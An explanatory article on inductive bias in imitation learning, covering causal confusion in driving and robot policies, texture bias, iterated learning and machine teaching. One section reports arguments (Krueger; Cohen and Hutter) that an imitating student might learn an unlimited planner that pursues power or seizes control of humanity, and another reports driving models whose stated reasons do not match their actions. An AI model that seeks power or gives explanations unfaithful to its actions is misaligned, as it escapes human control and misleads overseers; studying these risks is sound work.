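# Teacher and student inductive biases: why imitating demonstrations can fail when the student learns differently

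## Teachers, students and inductive bias

In imitation learning, a machine learns a skill from examples of another agent performing it. The machine is called the student, and the other agent, which can be a person or another machine, is called the teacher. The method suits tasks that are easier to do than to specify, such as driving a car or answering a question in good prose. The examples cover only some cases, but the student has to act in the others too.

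*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for robots built around this difficulty. A person makes tea on video by steeping a tea bag, and a robot must then do the same in its own scene. The robot receives only the video, with no other description of the task and no indication of how much its scene differs. If the scene matches the video, copying the movements is enough. If the tea bag lies in front of the robot instead of to its right, the same movements miss it, and the robot must reach the same end state another way. If there are loose leaves instead of a bag, the robot can't reach that exact end state, but it can still carry out the task of making tea. In the last version there is only matcha powder, which is mixed instead of steeped, so the robot can at best serve the purpose behind the demonstration.

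The video is consistent with "repeat these movements", "bring the objects to this state" and "make a hot drink". Showing the task a few more times in the same kitchen would not distinguish between them, so something other than the demonstrations must determine what the robot does with the matcha.

### Why a student needs a bias

A student's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. The term "bias" is neutral here. Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no such preference cannot generalize.

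*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 objects as learning material. Each is red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, and striped or solid. A teacher has some class of these objects in mind, out of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classes. Suppose the teacher labels four objects. A small striped red square and a small solid red triangle belong to the class; a big striped red square and a small solid blue square do not. That leaves 2¹² = 4,096 classes that fit the labels. Any given unlabelled object is in half of them, because for every class that contains it there is another that differs only in leaving it out. A student that treats all fitting classes alike can therefore only guess, and further labels do not help with the objects still unlabelled. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) likewise conclude, in *Acquisition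 of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, that a learner without bias classifies unobserved cases no better than random guessing does.

If the student considers only classes that it can describe by listing required features joined by "and", then "red and small" is the only description that fits the four labels. That description also determines the labels of the other twelve objects, though possibly wrongly. According to the summary of the no-free-lunch theorem in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020), generalization requires some set of preferences over functions, and any learning algorithm will generalize better on some kinds of problem than on others. Whether a bias is good or bad therefore depends on the rule the teacher follows.

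### Where a neural network's bias comes from

The bias in the example is an explicit restriction, whereas a neural network's bias comes from several design choices, many of which engineers make for other reasons, such as speed.

A network is a function with many adjustable values, its weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. As Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, the architecture (the number of units and the connections between them) fixes the set of functions from which training can select. Each setting of the weights picks out one of these functions. The loss also affects which function training selects, because it ranks imperfect functions. Squared error, for instance, penalizes one large miss more heavily than several small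 ones with the same total.

Then there is the learning rule, the procedure by which a learner changes itself in response to data. For most networks it is some version of gradient descent:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Some optimizers also use a matrix P, which rescales or turns the step. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimizer affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. A network's loss has many low points and each step uses only local information, so different step rules can lead to different solutions.

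The starting weights matter for the same reason. Stein and Raidl illustrate this kind of sensitivity with a ball on the peak of a gable roof, where a slight displacement decides which side it rolls down. The order of the data can matter too, because each update begins where the previous one left off. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, observe that when the other biases are weak, the initial state and the order of examples can affect the outcome arbitrarily.

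### Demonstrations, outputs and feedback

What a student acquires in the end is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), for action a in situation s. The most basic way to obtain a policy from a teacher is behaviour cloning, which trains the student by supervised learning to predict the teacher's action in each recorded situation. With D for the set of recorded pairs, its loss is

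$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The loss penalizes the student for each action the teacher took, and the penalty is larger the less probable the student made that action. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the standard training of language models is a special case. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the teachers are the people who wrote the text. The sum includes only recorded situations, so the loss does not measure how the student acts in any others it meets in use. The difference between the recorded situations and those met in use is called distribution shift.

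If the teacher is itself a model, it can supply more than the action it took. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and those outputs may include the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the loss in a form that covers the main variants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} \mathcal{D}\big(\pi_S^\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

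Distillation compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at each position n in a text y of length L_y, written in reply to a prompt x, and averages the discrepancies. The model that writes the text, denoted ρ, is the teacher in off-policy distillation and the student in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's text token by token.

The discrepancy 𝒟 is commonly a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Forward KL weights the log-ratio of the two probabilities by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of one half each and the student puts everything on "tea". Forward KL is infinite, because the student gives "coffee" zero probability and the teacher produces it half the time. Reverse KL is only 0.69, because the student only produces "tea", which the teacher also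 produces half the time. Behaviour cloning fits the same scheme. The teacher writes the text, and forward KL is estimated from the single token the teacher chose. Only one part of that estimate depends on the student, and it is the log-probability in the behaviour-cloning loss.

*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes feedback as information "given by the teacher on the performance of the learner". If a pupil writes 18 + 17 = 25, the teacher can mark it wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. All of these responses require an attempt by the pupil, but a demonstration does not. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular trajectory, meaning any particular course of behaviour by the student.

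A common form of feedback is a comparison. The teacher sees two courses of behaviour, A and B, and picks one. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

Here r is the reward, a score for how good the teacher considers the behaviour, and β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. At β = 1, if one option is better by one unit, the teacher picks it about 73% of the time. The same formula applies to a correction, where A is the improved behaviour and B is what the robot did, and to an emergency stop, where A is standing still from that moment on.

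Comments and corrections respond to what the student does, so they tend to cover situations the student already encounters, whereas demonstrations cover situations the teacher encounters. Neither covers every situation, and inductive bias determines how the student behaves in the rest.

### Five ways to differ

A student may prefer a different rule from the teacher's, even if each could follow either rule. When the demonstrations fit both, training then leads the student to the rule the teacher does not follow. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and gives the example of a student that fits high-order polynomials with a larger penalty on higher powers. Given points on a straight line, it returns that line, although countless other curves pass through the same points. A teacher who meant one of those curves would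 need to show a point off the line.

The student may also lack information that the teacher has. A person making tea knows that the kettle has just boiled, but a robot with only a camera may be unable to tell. Such knowledge is called privileged information, and the performance the student loses without it is called the imitation gap. Differences in memory can cause the same problem. Rohatgi and colleagues mention teachers whose actions depend on everything that has happened so far, paired with students that use only what they observe at the present moment.

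A student may also lack capacity. A small network can receive the same inputs as a large one and still have too few units to compute the same function. Engineers accept this risk whenever they distil a powerful model into a smaller one.

Two networks of the same design can start from different weights. A new network starts from random weights, while a student that is an existing language model starts from weights produced by all its training before the teacher's first example.

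Finally, a student may update itself differently from its teacher. If two systems behave alike but have different learning rules, training both on the same new example can make them behave differently in many other situations. A human teacher who changes their mind after one conversation, for instance, is not running an optimizer over a fixed loss. Behaviour cloning trains the student to match what the teacher did, and its loss contains no term for how the teacher would have learned.

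These differences overlap, since starting weights and learning rules help determine a student's preferences. The two deserve separate mention because networks with the same architecture, data and current behaviour can still differ in either one.

### Unlikely rules and impossible ones

How much a difference in inductive bias matters depends first on whether more data can overcome it. Suppose a student has an explicit prior, which is the weight it gives each possible rule before it sees any data. The prior favours rule A over rule B by a million to one, but the teacher follows B. In some situations, B predicts the teacher's action with certainty, while A gives it a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration of that kind doubles the odds on B. After 20 of them the two rules are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds are roughly a thousand to one for B. Demonstrations on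 which the rules make the same prediction don't change the odds. The student therefore needs more demonstrations that distinguish the rules, and another thousand videos of the same tea bag in the same place would not help.

If the prior weight of B is zero, doubling has no effect. Wilson discusses a bound in which the same contrast appears without Bayesian updating. For a rule h with prior P(h), n independent examples and an error measure between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

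$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The true error R(h) exceeds the error on the examples by at most the square-root term, which is larger for rules with a smaller prior. With δ at 5%, the term for a rule with a prior of one in a million is 0.29 after 100 examples and 0.029 after 10,000. For a rule with a prior of one half, it is 0.14 and 0.014. The low-prior rule's disadvantage shrinks as n grows, but if P(h) = 0, the term is infinite for every n.

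A student is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the teacher's behaviour, meaning that the teacher's policy lies outside Π, the set of all policies the student can represent. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the teacher's policy is in a finite Π, behaviour cloning with enough demonstrations brings the student's distribution of behaviour as close to the teacher's as one likes. With n demonstrations, the squared distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. When the teacher's policy is outside Π, no number of demonstrations removes the error that comes from the distance between the teacher and the nearest policy in Π. Much of the theory of imitation assumes that the teacher's policy is in Π. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls that assumption impractical, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a reason: teachers often work with richer representations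 than their students have.

Misspecification arises when the student lacks information or capacity that the teacher's behaviour depends on. By definition, a different preference, starting point or learning rule does not produce it, but the boundary is less sharp in practice. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer limits which functions a network can reach, so a student may be able to represent the teacher's policy but never reach it with its own learning rule.

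Misspecification can also go undetected, because a student that cannot represent the teacher's rule may still make no errors on the training data, just like one that can. Suppose the teacher's class among the 16 objects is "red and small, or blue and big". The student that can only use "and" fits the four labels with "red and small", but is wrong about all four big blue objects. If the teacher then labels one of those as belonging to the class, no description available to the student fits all five labels. Utgoff and Mitchell treat this as proof that the bias is inappropriate, assuming the teacher labelled correctly. In their example, a method for solving integrals works for the fifth and seventh powers of the cosine but fails for an even power, and the description language has a term for "integer" but none for "odd integer".

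## How the same demonstrations teach different students different rules

### The odds between two braking rules

A student that can represent the teacher's rule may still learn a different one. Suppose a student learns when to brake from video of a driver that also shows the dashboard. Two rules fit nearly everything in the recordings. Rule A is "brake for pedestrians", which is what the driver does. Rule B is "brake when the dashboard brake light is on", which works because pressing the pedal switches the light on. A light is easier to pick out of an image than a pedestrian, so suppose the student starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of Rule B.

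For two rules, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{i}\frac{P(a_i\mid s_i,A)}{P(a_i\mid s_i,B)}$$

Each demonstration multiplies the odds by the probability of the driver's action under A divided by its probability under B. The student assumes the driver errs 5% of the time. When the car is already braking for a pedestrian and the light is on, or the road is empty and the light is off, both rules give the driver's action a probability of 0.95, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

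The rules disagree when a pedestrian has stepped out and the light is still off. The driver presses the pedal, an action that has probability 0.95 under rule A and 0.05 under rule B, so the odds for A grow by a factor of 19. One such demonstration brings them to 19/9, or about 2 to 1, and a second brings them to about 40 to 1. A student that started at 9 to 1 for A would have favoured the right rule throughout, even on recordings where the rules never disagree.

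Such moments are rare, so the wrong rule is hard to notice. If one recorded moment in a hundred separates the rules, a student that follows B still predicts the driver's action 94.1% of the time, against 95% for a student that follows A. The average behaviour-cloning loss is 0.225 for B and 0.199 for A, so a network that learns to use the light first can reduce its loss only slightly by learning about pedestrians. Both students do well when tested on further recordings from the same driver. On the road, the student that follows B never starts to brake, because the light comes on only when the student brakes.

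### Causal confusion

The brake light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means that the student relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action in the demonstrations without causing it. In the example, masking the dashboard fixes the problem, so the student drives better with less information.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in five standard tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. The teachers were programs that had learned the tasks by trial and error. Two groups of students had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, but only one group also saw the teacher's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen.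 A teacher's action often resembles the one before it, so a student can predict the teacher well by repeating the last action, but it will perform the task badly if it follows that rule.

Both groups reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When they performed the task themselves, the students without the extra information approached the teacher's score as they got more demonstrations. The others needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the students that saw the extra number had lower loss on held-back demonstrations but played worse.

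De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' driving results from a near-photorealistic video game. A student that saw the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99 on a measure where lower is better). But it drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later treated this reliance on the previous action as a separate problem, called the copycat problem.

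De Haan and colleagues tried to expose the decoy with a statistical test on recordings from MountainCar. They measured how much each input reveals about the teacher's action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the decoy 0.027, so the test would have ruled out all three as causes. The true causes, the car's position and speed, add almost no information because they follow from the previous moment by fixed laws.

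The remedy, targeted intervention, creates the missing evidence. The method first divides the input into separate factors and trains one network to act on any subset of them, with the rest blanked out. Each subset is a hypothesis about what the teacher responds to. The student then tries different subsets in the task and records the total reward, or it asks the teacher about situations where the actions based on different subsets differ most. Because Pong's 30 factors form more than a billion subsets, the method estimates one weight per factor instead of testing every subset.

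Trying out subsets brought students in MountainCar and Hopper close to the level of students without the decoy within tens of attempts. It also matched that level in the Atari games Pong and UpNDown when both groups used the same compressed images. Asking the teacher questions worked on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games. The method depends on dividing the inputs cleanly into factors. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. De Haan and colleagues planted all these decoys and left realistic settings to later work.

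### Driving models and robots since 2025

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review the known cases and call these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They write that the one general remedy, asking the teacher during training, is resource-intensive, and that otherwise each case has needed its own fix. They also mention a dissenting view that attributes the failures to feedback-driven distribution shift.

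In recent work on driving, the cue that may mislead the student is the car's own motion rather than the brake light. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can get competitive results from its own motion and the navigation command alone. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, call this driving "by inertia". Roughly three quarters of the widely used nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. When they told a driving model called VAD that its speed was zero, its average error in planned position rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. The error of their own design, which keeps the car's motion out of one of its two branches, rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. Any competent planner needs to know its speed, so these results show that the models depend on speed but alone don't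 establish confusion. VAD's poorer results on turns, where past motion is a worse guide, are stronger evidence of it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem causal confusion explains. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, consider it the most significant factor when models drive by themselves, and they attribute much of it to the demonstrations. Human drivers stray from the middle of the lane because of style, weather or imprecise steering, and the student looks in the scene for a cause of each deviation. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, traced many failed turns in simulators to small, uncorrected heading errors inside the junction. This is a different fault, which removing decoys from the input would not necessarily fix.

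Two recent studies test more directly what driving models respond to. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked at the side. The light is a cause of the car's behaviour, the pedestrian could become one, and the parked car is irrelevant. On 7,285 questions about such distinctions, the best of 13 models, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing gives 45.8%. The ten models trained for driving did better on true causes than on irrelevant objects, by 6.8 percentage points on average, which indicates a tendency to treat whatever stands out as a cause. The three general-purpose models had the opposite tendency. In matched pairs, training for driving lowered scores by 2 to 34 points. However, across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had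 almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path.

A model's explanation of its own driving is no more reliable. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased from the camera images the object that a model had named as its reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always match them. Even on unedited images, Alpamayo-1.5 went to its stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202.

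Robots that follow instructions have a similar problem with camera positions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. These demonstrations fit both "do what the instruction names" and "do the task that belongs to this viewpoint." When the researchers gave the instruction for the second task but used the first task's viewpoint, the robot tended to carry out the first task. It succeeded in 20% of such new pairings of instruction and viewpoint. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75%.

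Although none of the added demonstrations showed the pairings in the test, they did show one viewpoint with two different tasks, which contradicts the viewpoint rule. A student could still have learned "follow the viewpoint unless the instruction names the third object". It mostly didn't, because its inductive bias in this case favoured the rule the researchers wanted.

Xing and colleagues also derive how strongly viewpoint and task are linked when two sets of recordings share neither. They measure the link on a scale from 0 to 1:

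$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

C is the total variety within the two sets, in bits, counting tasks and viewpoints separately. With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four tasks and four viewpoints per set, in all combinations, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The combinations are essential. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in a simulated experiment but gave each task its own viewpoints, success in new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that, in general, more robot data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation.

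Guo and colleagues describe a failure that more data cannot fix. A large robot model stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it from a human operator's interventions. The small network is trained to predict the human action minus the large model's action. If it receives the large model's action as an input, it can subtract that action exactly, but it must then predict the whole human action by itself. They prove that this is equivalent to plain behaviour cloning for any training set. The large model's skill no longer helps, and a small network trained on a few corrections can't replace it. They solve this by withholding the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, the complete method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

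### Shape and texture

A student can also prefer the wrong feature even when its actions don't affect what it sees next. People label photographs, and a network learns to reproduce the labels. In ordinary photographs a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so the network can usually produce the right label by judging either shape or texture.

Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture suggested different labels, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape about 96% of the time, while those of ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, matched it about 22% of the time. The same architecture reached about 81% after training on pictures repainted in random styles, in which texture no longer predicted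 the label, so it was capable of representing a shape rule.

Newer models have closed most of this difference. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% shape choices for a vision model of that size. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier and found 99% shape choices, slightly more than people make. But the score covers only one pair of features and excludes answers that match neither. Two students with equal scores may still misclassify different pictures.

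### What remains after many generations

If a student becomes the next student's teacher, a small pull towards its prior can accumulate. Researchers call such a chain iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish proved where it ends under certain conditions. Each student sees data d from the previous one, computes its posterior by Bayes' rule, draws one rule h at random according to that posterior, and produces data for its successor by following h. The probability of passing from rule h′ to rule h in one generation is

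$$P(h\mid h') = \sum_{d} P(h\mid d)\,P(d\mid h')$$

Now suppose that the probability of each rule in some generation equals its prior probability P(h′). The next generation then has

$$\sum_{h'}P(h\mid h')P(h') = \sum_d P(h\mid d)\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')P(h') = \sum_d P(h\mid d)P(d) = P(h)$$

If a teacher's rule is drawn from the prior, the student's rule also follows the prior. If the chain can get from every rule to every other and does not run in a fixed cycle, it approaches the prior from any starting point, and the first teacher's rule eventually has no influence.

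The braking rules show how fast this can happen. Suppose the first teacher follows A, every student has a prior of 10% for A, and each generation passes on one separating demonstration with the 5% error rate. The first student adopts A with a probability of 64%. The probability falls to 17% after five generations and just under 11% after ten. Using two separating demonstrations per generation slows the decline, so the probability is still about 34% after ten generations, but the limit remains 10%.

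The proof assumes that all students share one prior, know how rules produce data, learn only from their immediate predecessor, and sample a rule from the posterior. Students that instead always adopt the most probable rule can end up favouring it more strongly than their prior does. The result no longer applies if students receive fresh demonstrations from the original teacher, because they are then not learning only from their predecessors.

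Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) ran such chains with people in *Iterated Learning: Intergenerational Knowledge Transmission Reveals Inductive Biases*. Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another, and their answers became the training examples for the next participant. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. After nine participants, most chains had arrived at a rising line. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the procedure to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models Using Iterated In-Context Learning*, feeding its answers back as examples in new prompts. The priors they recovered, including some about everyday quantities, broadly resembled people's. People and language models may not satisfy the assumptions of the proof, so the result of a chain is only an estimate of the learner's prior.

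### A student that learns a cleaner planner

A preference for simple rules might also lead a student to learn something more capable than its teacher. Krueger (2019) observes in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible student that prefers simple explanations should learn a planning process in order to imitate them. It probably won't learn exactly the right one. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or stop caring about further gains beyond some point, and the student might infer the same planner without the limit. Such a planner could pursue resources and influence as means to its ends more than the person would.

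If the student's prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a rule, and describing the planning limit takes ten bits, the student initially favors the unlimited planner by about 1,000 to 1. Decisions on which both planners agree will never reduce those odds. Krueger lists reasons why the problem may not arise: the errors may be harmless, the approximation may be good enough, and designers can choose models that cannot plan in this way. He says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters.

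Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct a stronger form of the argument, in which "achieve X optimally" is simpler for the student than "achieve X as a human would", and the optimal way to achieve almost anything involves taking control of humanity. They reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense. Even when people make great efforts, as chip engineers do, their behavior is easy to distinguish from seizing the world to ensure success. The data therefore contain many separating demonstrations. If each multiplies the odds by 19, three are enough to overcome a lead of 1,000 to 1.

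Cohen and Hutter add that a student has to explain all of its data at once. Even if every recorded action in a few contexts happened to be optimal, a rule that optimizes in those contexts and imitates people everywhere else would be more complicated than one that imitates people throughout, so a student that prefers simple rules would be less likely to learn it. They also reject the idea that a student might settle on an explanation that is only nearly right. Training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, and if a small change improves the fit, an advanced student will probably make it.

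The reply is strong against a planner that would behave strangely in ordinary situations, but weaker against one that acts as a person would because it considers seizing control hopeless in every situation on record. Such a planner would act differently from a humanlike one only if it had an opportunity that no recorded person ever had. If the demonstrations contain no such case, they don't change the student's prior odds between the two.

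## What teacher and student assume about each other

Demonstrations that distinguish between two rules may be rare in ordinary recordings, but a teacher can provide them on purpose. To do that, the teacher needs to know how the student generalizes. The student also needs some idea of why the teacher takes an action, because its meaning can depend on whether the teacher is teaching or acting out of habit.

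### Choosing examples for a known student

Machine teaching is the search for the smallest set of examples from which a known student will learn a given rule. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student learning a cut-off on the line from 0 to 1, above which all points are positive. A student that receives labelled points at random needs about 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. A student that chooses which points to ask about can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples for any desired precision, one just below the cut-off and one just above. However, *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that no finite set of examples leaves only a single possible cut-off on a continuous line.

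Suppose the rule is "x is at least 0.5", and the teacher gives a negative example at 0.49 and a positive one at 0.51. If the student considers only cut-offs, every rule that fits has its cut-off between those two points, so the student is wrong on at most 1% of the line.

Another student considers intervals and picks the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. From the same two examples it learns that 0.51 is the only positive point, which is wrong for nearly half the line. Adding a positive example at 1.0 extends its interval to run from 0.51 to 1.0, so it misses only the stretch from 0.50 to 0.51. The extra example doesn't help the student that uses cut-offs, because any cut-off that makes 0.51 positive makes 1.0 positive too. Both students can represent the rule and fit the two original examples perfectly, but the interval student learns the wrong rule because the teacher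 chose those examples for the student that uses cut-offs.

For some students, the best example is an incorrect one. Zhu and colleagues consider a student that learns the slope θ of a line through the origin from a single point (x, y). Ordinary least squares recovers the slope from any point on the line except the origin. Ridge regression adds a penalty λθ², which pulls the slope towards zero, so the student learns

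$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}$$

If the true slope is 2 and λ is 1, the correct point (1, 2) teaches this student a slope of 1. To teach it a slope of 2, the teacher has to present the point (1, 4), from which the least-squares student would learn a slope of 4. A teacher who doesn't know λ can't teach the slope exactly with any finite set of examples, but can estimate λ by asking the student to predict some new points.

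### Teaching a student of unknown kind

A teacher who doesn't know whether a student uses cut-offs or intervals could present all three examples, which would teach either kind of student. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues prove in *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019) that this strategy can require as many examples as labelling everything.

In one construction, each item has several numerical features that are either all positive or all negative, and the positive items belong to the class. The student classifies items by a cut-off on a single feature, but the teacher doesn't know which one. With three features, the positive items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the negative items are the same with minus signs. Suppose the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3). A student that looks only at the second feature sees positive items with the values 2 and 3, so it may place its cut-off at 1.5 and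 get the missing item wrong. The same can happen with any other item, so the teacher has to label all six. With 1,000 features there are 2,000 items to label, although two would be enough if the teacher knew which feature the student used.

The teacher can do much better by testing the student between lessons. In Dasgupta and colleagues' procedure, the student returns a rule that fits all the examples so far, and the teacher checks it on every item. The teacher keeps a weight for each item and doubles it when the student gets the item wrong, until the weights of the current errors add up to at least 1. An item becomes a teaching example when its weight passes a threshold drawn at random beforehand, so the teacher tends to pick items that the student has repeatedly got wrong. If there are m items, H is the set of rules the student considers and t examples would suffice for a teacher who knew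 H, the expected number of examples is at most

$$\big(1+t\log_2(2m)\big)\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

Here δ is the accepted probability that teaching takes more rounds than the theorem allows. For a cut-off among 4,000 points, with t = 2 and δ = 10%, the bound is about 285 examples. In an experiment with 4,000 points in a moon-shaped pattern, 19 examples brought the student to within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000.

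The guarantee requires that the correct rule is in H and that the student fits every example it receives. The teacher must also check every item, which Dasgupta and colleagues prove is unavoidable when H is unknown. They consider the procedure better suited to teaching machines than people. Liu and colleagues (2018) take a similar approach in *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching*. Their teacher gives the student exams to estimate its state, and they prove that the student then learns faster than it would without a teacher.

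Human teachers can't test a robot on thousands of items, but the robot can show them its predictions while they teach. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people to teach a virtual robot to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. In one condition, the robot started with a strong prior for the nearest bin. When the robot moved towards its predicted bin before each demonstration, people gave it more outer-ring examples and it learned the task better.

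In another condition, the robot could not represent shape, so no example could teach it the outer-ring rule. Seeing its guesses led people to give more examples, and the robot's final performance was worse. They did judge its abilities more accurately, and eventually realized that it could not learn the rule. In a follow-up, a physical robot with the strong prior turned its head towards the bin it expected, but only nine of 17 participants understood the signal. The robot learned better from those nine but not from the others.

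### Teaching towards what the student can do

A student that can't follow the teacher's best demonstration may still learn from another one. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, study this in inverse reinforcement learning, where the student infers the goal (reward function) behind demonstrated behaviour and then acts on it. Their students also have their own preferences, which the paper compares to a robot demonstrating roast chicken to a vegetarian in a cookery lesson.

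Suppose a star is worth 1.0 and a plus sign 0.9, and there is time to collect ten objects. The best plan is to collect ten stars, but the student avoids the area around the stars and will collect at most one. If it matches the demonstrated totals of ten stars and no plus signs as closely as it can, it collects one star and no plus signs, for a reward of 1.0. One star and nine plus signs would earn 9.1, but those totals are further from the demonstrated ones. A teacher who knows about the restriction can demonstrate collecting one star and nine plus signs, which the student can match.

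Tschiatschek and colleagues compared teachers that ignored a student's preferences with teachers that took them into account, using simulated grids with objects to collect. A student with no restrictions earned about 8 on average with either kind of teacher. A student that avoided places next to the stars earned 0.01 when the teacher ignored its preferences and 7.20 when the teacher considered them, because the ordinary demonstrations had taught it nothing about the objects it was willing to collect. The student with the most restrictions gained less, improving from 0.00 to 1.30.

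Further tests used a somewhat different type of student, whose preferences were strict limits. The teacher who ignored these limits scored 3.94, and the teacher who knew them scored 7.62. A third teacher did not know the limits but observed the student after each lesson and adjusted the next demonstration. It scored 7.64, practically the same as the teacher who knew them. A fourth, cautious teacher assumed every limit that any of the students had and scored only 1.68, worse than the teacher who ignored the limits.

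### Doing a task and showing it

People demonstrate differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had participants cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and the participants knew which were which. One group played for points. The researchers told each participant in the other group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

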